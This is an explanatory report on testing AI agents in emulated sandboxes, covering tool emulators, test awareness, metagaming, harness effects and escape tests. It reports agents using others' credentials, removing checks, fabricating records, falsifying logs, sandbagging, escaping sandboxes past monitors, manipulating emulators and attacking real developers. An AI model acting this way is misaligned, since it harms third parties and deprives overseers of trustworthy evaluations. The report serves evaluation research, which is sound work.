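The emulator can be an ordinary program or a second language model. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced ToolEmu, an influential system that uses a language model to test agents with risky tools without building each tool first. GPT-4 reads a tool's description, the calls so far and the new call, then writes what the tool might return. In an adversarial mode, it also creates conditions in which the agent is likely to cause harm. Another model reads the record and judges whether the agent did anything dangerous.

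The first ToolEmu benchmark had 36 sets of tools and 144 test cases. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu reported would be genuine failures in the real world. Ruan and colleagues also reproduced six of seven severe failures from an emulated command line on a real one. This took eight hours, whereas ToolEmu had found the failures in under 15 minutes.

ToolEmu was fast, but nearly a third of the failures it flagged were false. That makes it acceptable for finding problems to investigate but poor for measuring how often an agent fails. According to the automatic judge, even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. If the same share of those failures were false, the true rate would be closer to 16%. The human review also could not detect failures that a real tool would have provoked but the emulator did not.

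Later systems automate more of the test. In Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, an auditor model plays the user, invents the tool results and can rewind the conversation to try something else. If the auditor rewinds whenever the tested model mentions that it may be in a test, the final conversation contains no such remark, so the reported rate of test awareness depends on whether the evaluators count the discarded versions.

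OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents that alter tasks and environments, observe how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked progress, and making up replacement records without telling the user. Because the auditors keep changing the situation until something goes wrong, this kind of search can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is.

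Companies also use emulation to screen ordinary products. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes tests of customer-service agents at the bank Nubank. The agents see the same tool descriptions as in live use, but tools that would read or change customer records return invented responses in the correct format. A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes less than ten minutes. The tests caught faulty tool calls and a server set up without the component that recognises tool calls. Nubank still bases its release decisions on results with real customers.

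### Exact rules or plausible guesses

A rule-based emulator of the bank stores each balance as a number. It rejects any transfer that exceeds the balance, deducts the amount of any other transfer, and always returns the same result for the same call and balances. Graders can compare the final balances with the correct ones. The emulator is also symbolic in the sense used for proofs. Its states are balances and its actions are tool calls, so a model checker could confirm that no sequence of calls creates money.

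The emulator can do only what somebody programmed, so an agent that tries to freeze the account or telephone the branch gets an error. This may hide the unexpected behaviour that the evaluators hoped to find. There is also a specification gap, because the emulator may exactly imitate a simplified bank that differs greatly from a real one.

A model-based emulator can respond to almost any request, including calls to tools that nobody has built. But unless something else records the state, the balance of a simulated bank account exists only in the text of earlier responses, and the emulator has to work it out again each time. It may report £200 after the first transfer and wrongly report £500 twenty calls later. Even if only 1% of calls produced a contradiction, a run of 100 calls would have a 63% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The tested agent could then fail because the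 bank's responses were inconsistent, or realise that the bank was not real.

The agent can also influence a model-based emulator through what it writes. If the agent claims in a payment note that the bank has already approved a larger transfer, a program that checks numbers would be unaffected, but a language model might treat the claim as true. The agent would gain no real money, but it would have corrupted the test results.

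These weaknesses are a good reason to combine the two kinds. A program can hold anything that must stay consistent, such as balances and permissions, while a model writes the emails and small talk. OpenAI's method for coding tasks partly does this. A separate language model simulates the tool responses, using a snapshot of the real code repository and a record of the original tool calls and their results. This makes fewer responses pure invention, but the model must still generate one without a recorded result to draw on whenever the new agent does something the original did not.

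### OpenAI's cached web

The web is too large to emulate by hand. When OpenAI ended live internet access for frontier training, it gave its models what it calls an "offline world". *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* quotes the company's description of "a vast set of indexed and cached web content". Engadget adds that agents keep their browsers and their tools for operating a computer and running code. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI says models can still learn to browse, search and use applications there.

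A stored web page is about as realistic as an emulation can be for reading, because it was once the real page. Actions are harder to imitate, because a real website changes when somebody posts a comment or opens an account. A stored copy needs extra software to respond convincingly. Stored pages also go out of date, and an agent that keeps finding gaps may work out that it is offline.

How a cache handles a missing page also affects security. If it returns an error, nothing leaves the sandbox. If it fetches the page from the live site, it gives the agent a route out, as the shared package store did. OpenAI's research containers had an earlier service called WebCache, which offered internet content under central controls. According to OpenAI, agents used it in May 2026 to reach live websites and make changes on one of them, so a service called a cache is not necessarily sealed.

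Even a fully offline copy of the web does not keep the agent from reaching the internet. The research model that did so in September was working in the cached web at the time.

### Boundaries made only of words

A few writers on internet forums have described forms of "symbolic containment", in which a specially written prompt alone is supposed to confine a model's reasoning. One proposal defines an interpretive state, an operator that updates it, a bounded "field" and a function that tells the model to halt. Its evidence is a handful of prompts tried on four models (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Grok). As predicted, the models repeated a pattern once or twice and then stopped, and they did not repeat it when the prompt lacked the operator.

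This is evidence that a prompt affects what a model writes, which nobody doubts. We would expect the same results if the models were simply following the prompt's suggestion. Even 12 independent successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%, and none of these trials involved an agent trying to get out. The notation resembles the formal models used in proofs, but no mechanism makes the language model obey it. If the model emitted a forbidden tool call after its "halt", an ordinary harness would execute it.

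*MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests how memories of earlier conversations distort a model's later answers. Of its 1,050 test cases, 200 concern safety. In these, the conversation history establishes a false rule, sometimes as part of a fiction or a sandbox, and the final question is about the real world.

In one example, the conversation history contains the rule that "teratogenic effects" means "enhanced developmental plasticity". Teratogenic substances actually cause birth defects. The rule is applied several times before the conversation moves on to unrelated matters. The user then asks whether a drug with teratogenic effects is reassuring. There is no statement that the earlier rule has lapsed, so the model has to recognise this itself.

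| Model | Safety score with no history | With the full history | With four systems that condense or select memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 95.9 | 81.9 | 56.2 to 69.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 91.2 | 65.8 | 56.2 to 69.2 |

Neither model did badly without the history, so the questions were not too hard. The scores combine correctness with format, relevance and efficiency, so a score of 81.9 does not mean 18.1% of the answers were dangerous. Both models were much less capable than the best models by late 2026. But the drops in score are large, and they matter for evaluators who use an agent with persistent memory. Something the agent accepted as true during a test could affect its advice afterwards, unless the evaluators erase its memory along with the container.

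Wang and colleagues also tried to fix this with a prompt that tells the model to look for such traps before it uses a memory. With one of the memory systems on Gemini, the prompt raised the average score across all four kinds of trap by 14.9 points, nearly back to the score without memory. This is a useful improvement, but the prompt is also just text, and its effect again depends on the model.

An enforced boundary, such as a firewall, would not keep a test's false rules out of the model's later advice either, because it doesn't check what the model believes. Keeping them out requires a new model session with an empty memory.

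### How well simulations predict real use

Even with perfect containment, evaluators want to know whether an agent that behaves well in a simulation will behave well outside it. Singh and colleagues argue that a simulator can establish this only with calibration against reality, an estimate of the uncertainty, and evidence that results transfer.

The most direct evidence of this kind comes from Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had an unreleased model write the next reply, which no user saw. Another model counted each kind of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast how often it would occur after release. Once the model was released, they made the same count on real traffic and compared the two.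 They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases in the GPT-5 series.

In 84% of cases where the real rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall. In the categories where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen for their difficulty, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the usual tests 54%. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

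The rates vary so widely that a correlation like that is possible even though individual forecasts were often wrong by a factor of two to five. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better on the rates that changed substantially, which are the ones developers most need to know about.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", a kind of cheating that had first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues then reran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations, so that only the environment differed. Most of the large errors remained. They concluded that the imitation of the production environment, including its tools, was a bigger source of error than the choice of conversations. With a perfect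 imitation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

This is strong support for realistic emulators, but it provides little evidence about sandbox escapes. The method simulated one reply at a time, and the main experiments excluded OpenAI's coding agent. The method was designed to detect new misbehaviour that occurs in at least 0.003% of cases (about 1 in 33,000). Many serious failures are probably rarer or appear only after hundreds of tool calls.

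OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed that year in ways the company's tests before deployment had missed. The failures appeared during limited use by OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and found that better results on these tests went with safer behaviour in later use. Simulations can therefore be useful for measuring known problems, but somebody often has to discover those problems in real use first.

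### Test awareness

Part of the gap between simulated and real behaviour may come from models noticing the simulation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, states that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation.

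The model did not necessarily behave differently in the 96% of runs where it considered that it might be in a test, because considering a possibility is weaker than believing it. However, this leaves very little evidence about how the model behaves when the thought doesn't occur to it. If evaluators see no misbehaviour in 1,000 such runs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate in the test. But if only 40 of those runs contain no thought of a test, the limit for runs of that kind is about 7%. The model may also have recognised the test in some of those 40 runs without writing that it had.

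The possibility that a model recognises a test without writing this down in its reasoning has become more serious. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any working. For the models it had tested before, the equivalent was about six minutes. Recognising a test presumably takes much less thought than solving such problems. OpenAI has found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor is watching.

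Test awareness also makes escape tests harder to interpret. In another AISI experiment, models tried to leave simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The 45% figure is better for estimating skill, while the 16% figure would be better for estimating risk if the refusals were reliable. But a model that suspects a test may refuse more or less often than it would in use.

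### Which way awareness pushes

Models sometimes behave better when they think they are being tested, which can make test results too optimistic, but some evidence suggests the opposite effect.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) studies a broader habit it calls metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight outside the scenario. During one stretch of o3's training, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. This training rewarded skill and included no alignment tests, so the habit probably arose because thinking about the grader helps earn rewards in general.

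Metagaming accompanied both good and bad behaviour. In one scenario, the model could falsify a log to avoid a penalty. Between the end of that stretch of training and the release of o3, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In another scenario, the model learned that a high score would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to underperform. Metagaming there rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the improvement in the first scenario came from better motives or from the model no longer mentioning the grader.

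In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI reports that models that metagamed a lot obeyed warnings more often in production than in similar tests. The models' beliefs about what was being tested helped explain the difference. For example, a model that sees a blocked path as a puzzle may think that getting past it is the right answer. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in production, so the tests could rank models even though they gave the wrong rate of obeying warnings.

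Awareness that a setting is artificial can make a model's behaviour look better or worse depending on the scenario, so evaluators can't apply a fixed correction and have to measure the effect each time. The best method is to run the same scenario twice with a single difference, such as a clue that the setting is artificial, and compare what the model does. Anthropic used this method to replay its hacking incidents and found that evidence of a real target changed what Mythos 5 said much more than what it did.

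Developers do not always publish such comparisons. Anthropic reported that test awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, test awareness changed these choices. The criticism seems fair, because the 43% figure doesn't show whether the audit made the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

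The same uncertainty affects the July incident at AISI. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested afterwards, but disagreed about why newer models did better. Newer models may have been better trained or better at recognising tests, and more runs of the same scenario would not show which.

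Bad behaviour is easier to interpret than good behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 often argued, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results.

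If a model has good reason to believe that the people it attacks are simulated, the attack is arguably harmless, especially in a hacking exercise. But a model that reaches this belief by bad reasoning could also reach it in real use, as Mythos 5 did in July. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it thinks the setting is simulated. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test deserves less weight, because the suspicion may be the reason for it.

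### What the harness changes

A test's results also depend on the prompt and tools that the harness supplies, which can differ a great deal between a research test and a product.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of how often a model working on ExploitGym compromises systems outside its task. The test compared the plain harness and short general prompt that OpenAI uses for research with the harnesses and prompts of its released products. According to OpenAI's technical report, the production harness and prompt could cut such compromises to less than 1% of the original rate in preliminary experiments. In one passage, OpenAI attributes this reduction to the harness of Codex, its coding agent, and in another it gives a similar reduction for the ChatGPT harness.

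The 1% is relative to the original rate. If the plain setup led to a compromise in 20% of runs, the production setup would do so in fewer than 0.2%, which could still mean up to 20 compromises in 10,000 runs. OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so the result doesn't show which mattered. A production prompt might also make the model less likely to treat the task as a test, or more likely to take warnings seriously.

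The finding makes it risky to apply the result of a bare test to a product, or the reverse. A model that often attacks outside systems under a research prompt may rarely do so in Codex, and a good result in Codex doesn't make the same model safe to test under a bare prompt, which is how the July attack happened. Evaluators who want to know how a product behaves should test it with its real prompt, tools and reviewers. To find the most a model can do, they should remove these and assume that only the sandbox boundary will contain it.

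The hundredfold reduction is also the best evidence so far that instructions are worth having, though a different task or a newer model could still undo the effect. OpenAI's products also use a second model to review tool calls that need special permission before they run. In OpenAI's preliminary tests on records of the July attack, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Unlike a prompt, it can block an action after the first model has requested it, but only if it detects the danger.

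### Realistic targets and real ones

More realistic tests should be more informative, and the errors in OpenAI's forecasts support this. Models are getting better at detecting flaws in simulations, so an environment that passed as real with one generation may not with the next. Evaluators therefore have to keep improving their simulations to get equally useful results.

A convincing imitation of a company is hard to tell from a real one, as the mix-ups over names at Anthropic and Google showed. AISI's tests combined simulated corporate networks with live internet access. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes an agent that judged that the public website it was using was probably real but still concluded that two developers it found there were part of the exercise. Live access was standard in AISI's hacking tests at the time but no longer is, according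 to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Evaluators could give every fictional company an obviously fictional name, or use internet addresses reserved for examples. This would prevent accidental attacks on real businesses, but the model would immediately detect that it was in a test. Evaluators could also search for each invented name beforehand and reject any already in use. This takes little effort and keeps most of the realism, but it won't catch every resemblance, and an agent that can't find its intended target may look for another.

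Realism conflicts severely with safety only when the network is open. In a sealed sandbox, an agent that mistakes one company for another cannot reach either, so evaluators can make the imitation as convincing as they like. If the sandbox may not be sealed, adding realism removes one of the few remaining protections, the chance that the agent will recognise where the exercise ends.

A slower risk is that a model trained for months in a cached web, where its actions affect no one, might learn to assume that websites are imitations. There is no direct evidence of this yet, but it would be worth checking how models trained offline behave when they first use the live internet.

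### Telling the model the truth

Evaluators also have to decide what to tell the model about its surroundings. They may call a real-looking setting a simulation so that the model will agree to attack it, which is dangerous if the boundary fails, as with the mistaken prompt in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). They may also call a simulation real so that the model will behave naturally, but if they do this routinely, models may learn to doubt such statements, including true warnings.

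Honesty alone would not have prevented that mistake, because the people who wrote the prompt believed what it said. Stating limits as instructions, as Anthropic later advised, avoids the problem. Prompt writers could also list the machines that belong to the test and instruct the model to treat everything else as real and leave it alone. That would also fit Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how the model should behave and advises it to act as if the consequences may be real even when it suspects a test.

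The main objection is that an announced test measures only how a model behaves in announced tests. This hardly matters for tests of skill. An announced exercise can still show whether a model can break into the target, and the model may try harder if it is told that it has permission. The objection is much stronger for tests of how a model behaves when nobody has warned it, because announcing the test changes what it measures.

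Even then, evaluators rarely need to lie, because they can leave out some facts and keep what they do say true. In the program-repair test, revealing that the notes contain a planted instruction would spoil the measurement. The evaluators could still truthfully tell the agent that it is working on copies and must not contact any outside address. The ban on outside contact might make the agent less likely to obey the planted instruction, so the evaluators should use the same wording in the test as in the product.
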